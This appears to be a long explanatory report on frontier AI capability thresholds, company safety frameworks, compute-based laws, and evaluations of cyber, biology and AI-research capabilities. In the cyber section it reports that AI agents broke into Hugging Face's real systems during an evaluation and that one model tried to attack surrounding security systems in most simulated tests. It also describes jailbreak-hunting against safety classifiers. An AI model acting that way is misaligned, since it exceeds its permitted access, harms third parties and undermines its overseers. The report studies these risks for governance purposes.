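The last step is to decide which safeguards a positive or unclear result requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold for amateurs.

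These protections, known as ASL-3, include classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks and controls who gets exemptions. It guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run a copy without the classifiers.

Safeguards need to be tested as well as capabilities. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it has built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to find at least as much as all the bounty hunters combined. Anthropic says it met this goal in October, but the company set the goal and judged the result itself.

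### Tripwires

A developer can set a threshold by promising that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that it will delay the model if necessary. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls capability X a tripwire. Companies had published their first tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them, so Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, proposed some criteria.

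A tripwire should be a capability that might emerge fairly soon and that offers a plausible way to cause harm. The safeguards against it should need preparation, since a developer can apply an easy safeguard whenever the danger appears. The potential damage should be very large even after society responds. Karnofsky looked for a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a nontrivial chance of one costing more than $100 billion. Large-scale fraud might not qualify, because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents.

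Two of his six candidates are helping a nonexpert produce and release a weapon of mass destruction, and helping a moderately resourced state build far more damaging ones. Two more concern cyberattacks: strengthening such a state's operations, and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws. The last two are making professional persuasion much cheaper, and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

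Karnofsky's most useful idea is the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For the amateur, it would be a trial in which a model guides a nonexpert through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Testers might rarely run such a slow and expensive trial, but they could design cheaper tests of the skills a model would need to pass it. A model that passed the limit eval might still be harmless outside the laboratory. But nobody would have a practical way to find out, so Karnofsky thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that the danger is real.

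### How much risk is too much?

A tripwire marks where a capability becomes worrying, but it doesn't determine how much danger is acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that developers should decide that first by setting a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have such thresholds. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

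An invented example shows how such a limit could set a capability threshold. Suppose that five amateurs a year seriously attempt a biological attack, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and that a successful attack kills 50,000 people on average. If AI raises the chance of success to *q*, the expected number of extra deaths a year is

5 × (*q* − 1/10,000) × 50,000

Suppose also that society will accept at most 100 extra expected deaths a year from this source.

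| Chance of success with AI | Added annual probability of an attack | Extra expected deaths a year | Decision without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.05% | 25 | Release |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.2% | 100 | Borderline |
| 1 in 100 | 4.95% | 2,475 | Don't release |

Only one input changes between the rows, and reasonable experts could defend any of these values. The same equation can be used to set the capability threshold. Given the limit of 100 deaths, AI must not raise an amateur's chance of success above 1 in 2,000. The equation also shows how effective safeguards have to be. In the worst row, safeguards that denied help to 96% of attackers would reduce the expected deaths to 99.

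No trial could check that threshold directly. To be 95% confident that the true chance was below 1 in 2,000, testers would need about 6,000 amateurs to try and all of them to fail, so they have to rely on easier tests and judgement.

Risk limits from other industries are also hard to apply to AI. According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death "broadly acceptable" if it is below one in a million per plant-year. Few people live close enough to a plant to face that risk. If the same limit applied to all eight billion people, it would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year.

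Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds would still help, because a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that the risk it has found is acceptable. But they note that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. Setting the limit also means weighing harms against benefits, which is as much a political choice as a technical one. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. This seems right for now. Risk estimates are too unreliable to determine whether to release a model, but making them requires people to state how many attackers and deaths they are assuming.

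### What experts agree on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how much they agreed with 98 statements. The experts generally wanted several kinds of threshold for different purposes. They thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. Most also wanted companies to tell the public when a model crosses a threshold.

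They agreed much less about what should happen next, how to justify a particular threshold and how many levels there should be. They were divided about thresholds for training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), but widely agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

The survey may overstate how much participants agreed. It never asked directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its questions may have implied they were. Some participants volunteered doubts anyway. The number of respondents also fell from about 160 on the first question to about 113 on the last.

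### Three companies' frameworks

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Capabilities covered | Levels | What a level triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known types of chemical and biological weapon; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | One threshold for each | Known weapons: ASL-3 protections. Novel weapons: the same protections for more uses. Sabotage: published risk analysis. Automated research: much stronger security, logging of AI development and alignment tests |
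| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | High: could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: could open unprecedented new ones | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment (exploratory) | One or two "critical capability levels" in each area | A recommended level of security, and a reviewed argument that the model is safe to release |

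The companies agree most closely on the threshold for AI that helps an amateur create a known weapon. They disagree about persuasion, which OpenAI dropped and Google DeepMind added, and about cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold.

Thresholds with similar names can also mean different things. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's levels for AI research as not reached. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The two companies may have made different amounts of progress, but they also used different definitions.

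### Anthropic's rewrite

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level and the safeguards weren't ready. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that unconditional promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

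Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a significant lead with a highly capable model but lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation the company says it fears. It would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision until the pressure to continue is greatest.

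In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's argument about competition is somewhat persuasive, but any company could use it, and if they all did, thresholds would not stop any of them.

Later revisions mostly concerned what would count as crossing a threshold. The threshold for automated AI research can be crossed in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year makes the effective scale of training 9 times larger, a year at double the rate makes it 81 times larger. In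 July, Anthropic added that the second way requires real acceleration, so it wouldn't count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements could be true, since the policy lets the company act on a doubling it expects. Acting on forecasts is sensible because the research behind a better model is finished by the time its test results appear, but Zinner points out that outsiders can't check the forecasts.

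At the end of the month, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. The policy's plan for this threshold mentions neither measure.

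### Vague thresholds and interested judges

The most common complaint about capability thresholds is that they are vague. "Significantly help" could describe anything from a useful summary to complete instructions. More exact wording doesn't always solve the problem. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. In the example above, that is the difference between a 76-fold and an 81-fold increase in a year, which is too small for any measurement of AI progress to detect reliably.

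Karnofsky replies that companies are already building more capable systems, so they shouldn't wait for a perfect definition before committing to safeguards. A rough threshold can still prompt preparation, but it works less well as a rule for stopping, because a company with a lot of money at stake can usually find an interpretation that lets it continue.

That problem is worse because the company also interprets the test results. Anthropic (2026) reports some small lapses of its own. In 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, which could have made models look less capable than they were. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. That may be right, but the same company committed the lapses, found them and assessed their consequences.

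Outside review helps. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR then reviewed the same part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

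METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and takes no payment for such work, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR found that the public report understated the acceleration in AI development, but Anthropic's redactions limited how much METR could explain. A co-founder of Anthropic said that publishing the causes of the acceleration might show others how to go faster. He may well be right, and if so, some of the most important evidence about this threshold will stay private.

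The policy requires a full outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company must brief regularly on its risk reports, can request a review of any report. Anthropic based its November decision on future models, so it is unclear whether a report on its current models would need a review if the Trust did not request one.

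### How laws select models

Lawmakers can't test every model for every danger, so they start with training compute, which is easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

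By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A model trained with that much compute would fall under the EU's presumption, but not under the Californian and New York laws, which start at 10^26.

The presumption means that the developer has to find out whether Llama is dangerous. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which offers one way to comply, lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers who follow the code are also expected to define levels of risk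 and say in advance which ones they would accept.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers above the compute threshold with annual revenue over $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains their capability thresholds, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, selects developers in much the same way but gives them 72 hours to report. Both laws let developers decide what level of capability counts as dangerous, although a company that misstates or ignores its published framework can now be fined.

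California defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This threshold is a tenth of Karnofsky's lower one, so a company could follow his criteria and still overlook dangers that the law covers.

Compute is a crude guide to danger, as Koessler and colleagues stress. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and better methods get more capability from the same number of operations. A fixed compute threshold therefore lets more dangerous models through each year. But a regulator can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute as an initial filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and the EU's rule works roughly that way.

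### Dangers nobody listed

A compute filter also partly addresses the objection that a list of dangerous capabilities will miss some, because it selects a large model for scrutiny without anyone having to guess what the model will be good at. Someone still has to decide what to look for, though, and the company lists differ even on familiar dangers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats. He understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

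Karnofsky left some dangers off his list because another tripwire should give early warning of them. For example, AI that could do research in many fields might create many kinds of threats, so he used AI research as a proxy for the other fields. Anthropic gives similar reasons for testing AI research first, because models are probably strong at it, it is easier to measure, and faster AI progress could bring the other dangers sooner. This approach works if models become good at AI research before they develop the other dangerous capabilities. A model that was mediocre at improving AI but excellent at designing weapons would not trigger that tripwire, so detecting the danger would require a separate weapons test.

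### Particular people as the yardstick

Most of these thresholds compare AI with particular kinds of people, though none requires it to resemble people in general. Karnofsky mostly chose his tripwires by imagining a model with the abilities of some kind of human expert, then asking what would happen if anyone could copy it and run it at scale.

Some thresholds describe a person the AI helps, and others a person it replaces. The science graduate in Anthropic's first threshold is someone the AI helps, so testers need to measure uplift. The threshold for novel weapons concerns a model that could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement likewise describes a model that is as useful to each OpenAI researcher as a capable mid-career engineer.

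One drawback of thresholds based on human performance is that people now use AI themselves. If testers compared each new model only with its predecessor, ten models in a row could each raise an amateur's chance of success by 30%. No single increase might look alarming, but together they would raise the chance almost fourteenfold. For novel weapons, Anthropic avoids this problem by suggesting a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI compares novices using its models with people using the tools of 2021.

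## Which came first, dangerous capabilities or human-level ability?

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, about a month before Jones and Bergen reported that it could pass for a person. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), published on release day, gives the results of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. Because both sets of results cover the same model, they can be used to check whether human-like conversation is enough to make AI dangerous.

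### The model that passed for a person

At the time, OpenAI rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas. It rated GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Low for cyberattack and autonomy. The Medium rating in biology meant that GPT-4.5 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI considered this a limited risk because such experts already know a great deal.

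The cyberattack tests were puzzles in which GPT-4.5 had to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. With 12 attempts at each puzzle, it solved 53% at high-school level, 16% at university level and 2% at professional level. In biology, it scored 56% on multiple-choice questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, above a human average of 40%. But when it had to explain in its own words how to fix a faulty laboratory procedure, it scored 18%, while the median PhD scientist scored 42%.

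OpenAI also compared GPT-4.5 with deep research, its tool for long research tasks.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Tricking another model into saying a secret word | 72% | 24% |
| Fixing faulty laboratory procedures | 18% | 28% |
| Fixing real software bugs | 38% | 68% |
| Setting up software and acquiring resources | 40% | 78% |

GPT-4.5 was three times as successful as deep research at the conversational trick and much worse at the practical work. General improvement over time can't explain the difference, because both systems came from the same company in the same month. Jones and Bergen didn't report a result for deep research, so it might have passed their test too. But the comparison shows that one model can be better than another at conversation and worse at the work that many serious harms would require.

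GPT-4.5 is therefore good evidence against the claim that passing for a person is enough for serious risk. It doesn't refute the full claim about conversation, reasoning and adaptation, because nobody had shown that GPT-4.5 matched people in all three. OpenAI also warned that better tools or prompting might bring out more ability than its tests had. The persuasion results are especially hard to interpret because the target was GPT-4o rather than a person.

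OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid a higher rating, because it could release a model only if the model rated Medium or below with safeguards in place, according to the web version of its *GPT-4.5 system card*. However, a model that solves 2% of professional hacking puzzles was probably not close to that limit for cyberattack.

### Cyberattack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

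A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten attempts and about 26% to 88% for six.

A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", gives better evidence of improvement. It focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, and is the closest of these tests to an attack on infrastructure. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never finished, but the newer version finished 3 of 10 attempts.

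Shorter tasks show the same trend. AISI estimates the length of a hacking task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. In February 2026 it calculated that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI had no harder tasks in the set, so it can't tell how much longer a task the model could complete.

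The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because no defenders were watching, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and AISI gave the models access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, but AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Attacking even weakly defended networks is clearly a dangerous capability, but whether it amounts to a serious risk depends on how many important systems are that weakly defended and who can use the model.

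OpenAI's ratings rose over the same period. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattack. A month later, OpenAI extended the corresponding safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra was Critical. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

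A model reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. Astra also found a way to turn an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system into full control.

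This is much stronger evidence than a takeover of an undefended network, though all of it comes from OpenAI. The published examples cover one browser and one operating system, while the first condition refers to "many" critical systems. Outsiders can't check how many other systems the unpublished evidence covers. A Critical rating makes a model sound impressive, but it also obliged OpenAI to add safeguards and restrict access, so the company had reasons both to give the rating and to avoid it.

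OpenAI's tests of what the models tend to do had a different result. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI built a simulation to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests with its production safeguards off, while Astra, the more capable attacker, never did. At least in OpenAI's simulation, the more capable model behaved better, so a rise in capability doesn't by itself show that a model's own behaviour has become more dangerous.

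### Biology

In biology, a large trial and the developers' ratings seem to disagree. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on laboratory tasks that model how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence, using safe materials. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models had no classifiers to block dangerous answers.

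Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with a success rate of 69% against 55%, but even this difference could have been chance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before they failed. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

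The participants could ask for help from models including GPT-4.5, which can pass for a person, but their difficulties had little to do with conversation. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource, perhaps because practical skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

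By then, two developers had added safeguards against this danger. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs, as High for biological and chemical weapons. That level means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and was taking a precaution. One employee told Fortune (2025) that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way, and participants in the trial could use GPT-5 during the trial's last two weeks.

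The trial and the ratings are compatible because they use different standards of proof. OpenAI adds safeguards when it can't rule out a danger. That may be the right policy even when the danger turns out not to exist, if missing a real one would be much worse. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate danger. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Actual success rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

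The trial is evidence against the largest fears about mid-2025 models. If AI had made novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task, the combined estimate would almost certainly have been higher. But the trial can't show what 2026 models would do, or how people with more practice at using AI would fare. It also left out some of the work a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

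Novices gained much more from AI when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, some with time limits as long as 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert results, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study was small, with 57 participants.

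The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. This complicates the argument that a human accomplice supplies what an AI lacks, because an accomplice may also ask the wrong questions or reject a correct answer. But in biology, a model still needs a person to do the laboratory work.

### AI research

Anthropic's figures for August 2026 show that AI is quickly taking on more of the company's research, but they don't measure how much faster the research is going. Anthropic rates AI's role on a scale from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI led or collaborated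 with people in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was at AL5.

If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). That is well short of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The real gain could be larger, because AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead. It could also be smaller, because the 26% is a share of tasks, which may take less than 26% of the time, and because supervising an AI takes time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic because people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

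Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up overall progress a lot. METR calculated a much larger acceleration, 1.97 times, from Anthropic's private data. The two don't necessarily conflict, because some of that acceleration could have come from other causes, such as more computing power.

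Staff surveys can't settle the matter, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, a problem METR raised in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR also objected that Anthropic hadn't accounted for how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. A system below the human-level threshold could therefore bring more powerful AI much closer while people still did the parts it was bad at.

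Anthropic didn't declare its threshold for automated research met until November 2026, and then it relied partly on what it expected from future models. Automated research is therefore the hardest of these dangers to assign a date to.

### The dates side by side

| Date | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 rated Low for cyberattack, Medium for biology | OpenAI |
| March 2025 | GPT-4.5 wins 73% of five-minute Turing test games | Jones and Bergen |
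| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 gets stronger safeguards against biological misuse, as a precaution | Anthropic |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent treated as High for biology, as a precaution | OpenAI |
| June–August 2025 | No significant gain for novices in the laboratory (published February 2026) | Hong and colleagues |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 gets an AGI Score of 57% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High for cyberattack | OpenAI |
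| March 2026 | Best score on ARC-AGI-3 is 0.50% | ARC Prize |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview takes over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts | AISI |
| May 2026 | Newer version succeeds in 6 of 10 | AISI |
| August 2026 | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | Anthropic |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra rated Critical for cyberattack | OpenAI |
| 3 September 2026 | Astra scores 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | ARC Prize |
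| November 2026 | Threshold for automated AI research declared met | Anthropic |

Many of these dates rest on developers' judgments of their own models. The 2025 biology ratings record when companies became worried, not when anyone showed that a novice could make a weapon. OpenAI's ratings also changed meaning in April 2025, when its *Preparedness Framework* cut the tracked areas to three. GPT-4.5's ratings therefore aren't on quite the same scale as Astra's.

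The results also come from different models, so Mythos Preview's attack and Opus 4.6's ARC-AGI-3 score, a month apart in the table, don't show that one system was good at hacking and bad at adapting. Showing that requires both results from the same model, as we have for these four.

| Model | Human-like ability | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Won 73% of five-minute Turing test games | Low for cyberattack, Medium for biology |
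| GPT-5 | Won 59% of 15-minute Turing test games; AGI Score of 57% | High for biology, as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 | Averaged 16 of 32 steps in the simulated attack |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Critical for cyberattack |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories and couldn't work out the rule of a simple card game, yet OpenAI rated it High because it thought the model might help a novice cause severe biological harm. If that rating rested on proof, GPT-5 would be a clear exception to the view that human-level ability is necessary for serious risk. Because the rating was a precaution, it shows only that a developer can have reason to worry about a model with large gaps in its abilities.

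The AGI Score can't date the arrival of human-level AI, because the highest official score is GPT-5's 57%. Chen and colleagues, using a broader standard, argued in February 2026 that human-level intelligence had already arrived. No model had finished AISI's simulated attack by then, so under their standard human-level ability came before that capability.

### Conversation came first

AI could pass for a person at least 13 months before Mythos Preview took over the simulated network, and 18 months before OpenAI rated Astra Critical. The gap may be longer, since Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, also won about half its games when Jones and Bergen tested it.

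This order fits the idea that human-like conversation is a warning sign. Someone who took the Turing test result as a warning would have had a year to prepare for AI that could attack networks by itself. But they couldn't have learned from that result which danger to prepare for, and GPT-4.5's scores on professional hacking puzzles would have made cyberattacks seem a distant danger. A single case is also very little evidence that human-like conversation reliably comes before dangerous capabilities.

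The order in which these abilities appeared can't show whether AI needs human-like conversation to be dangerous. Testing that would require a system that was dangerous but bad at conversation, and the leading developers build their best hacking systems from language models. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model specialised in programming, may be the closest to an exception, but Jones and Bergen didn't test it.

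### Adaptation came later, or at about the same time

For adaptation, the order depends on how dangerous a capability has to be to count. Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of a network attack, on average, while scoring 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar games. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts by May 2026. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the games in July, and GPT-5.5 is unlikely to have been much better at them. It seems a model could take over an undefended network while doing very badly at unfamiliar games.

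One likely reason is that real networks are fairly familiar to a language model. Companies use the same few operating systems and make the same mistakes, and people have written about both at length. ARC-AGI-3 was designed to remove this advantage. An attacker who already knows the usual weaknesses may need to adapt only when something unexpected happens, and fewer surprises were possible in AISI's simulations because they had no defenders.

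The gap in adaptation may also have been smaller than the scores suggest, because the standard harness and trouble reading the grids may have lowered the models' scores. The case against treating human-like conversation and adaptation as necessary for serious risk is therefore good but not conclusive, and it rests on a capability that has not been shown to pose a serious risk.

For attacks on well-protected systems, by contrast, Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in the same week that it matched people on ARC-AGI-3 in the more generous harness. The two-day gap reflects the launch schedule more than the order in which the abilities developed, since OpenAI already suspected the Critical capability in early August. Astra's results are consistent with human-like adaptation making AI dangerous, but also with developers simply improving both abilities at once. Either way, anyone who waited for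 the ARC-AGI-3 result before preparing for this danger would have had no time left.

All of this concerns adaptation within a single session. None of the tests in the timeline shows AI matching people at learning that lasts for weeks. If human-like adaptation includes such learning, Astra became dangerous even though no one had shown that it could adapt as people do.

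## When do capability tests mislead?

The order in which AI became dangerous and human-like is only as certain as the tests used to date each change. Tests for danger and tests for human-likeness both put a system in an artificial setting, limit its attempts and score the result, so they tend to go wrong in the same ways. Errors matter more in tests for danger. An overly strict Turing test means people learn a little late that a machine can imitate them, but a test that misses a model's ability to help with weapons may lead a developer to release the model without the safeguards it needs.

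### When the tester causes the failure

A test can greatly underestimate what a model can do if the prompting or tools are weak, an error called under-elicitation. For example, a persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in the Turing test, and a different harness raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tries to limit this error. Its staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set and check that it didn't run out of computing budget. Keeping the sets apart stops testers from adjusting the harness to suit the tasks they will score. The process usually takes at least a week or two.

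Even a careful tester's result is best treated as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because an attacker can spend months on the same work. AISI says this about its own hacking results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### Broken questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs. A model reads a description of each bug and changes the code, and hidden tests then check whether the fix works. OpenAI made the set in 2024 by having engineers filter out faulty problems from an older set. It became a standard measure of programming ability, which OpenAI tracks as part of its Preparedness Framework.

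By early 2026 progress on the coding test SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected correct code. Others checked for features that the description left out.

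That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. If nobody could pass them honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, barely above the best model.

Leaked answers, by contrast, raised scores. The bugs come from public code that many developers use for training, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now also labels the set "Flawed".

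OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after another audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the new tasks are broken too. A model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have passed some of them because lenient tests accept incomplete fixes.

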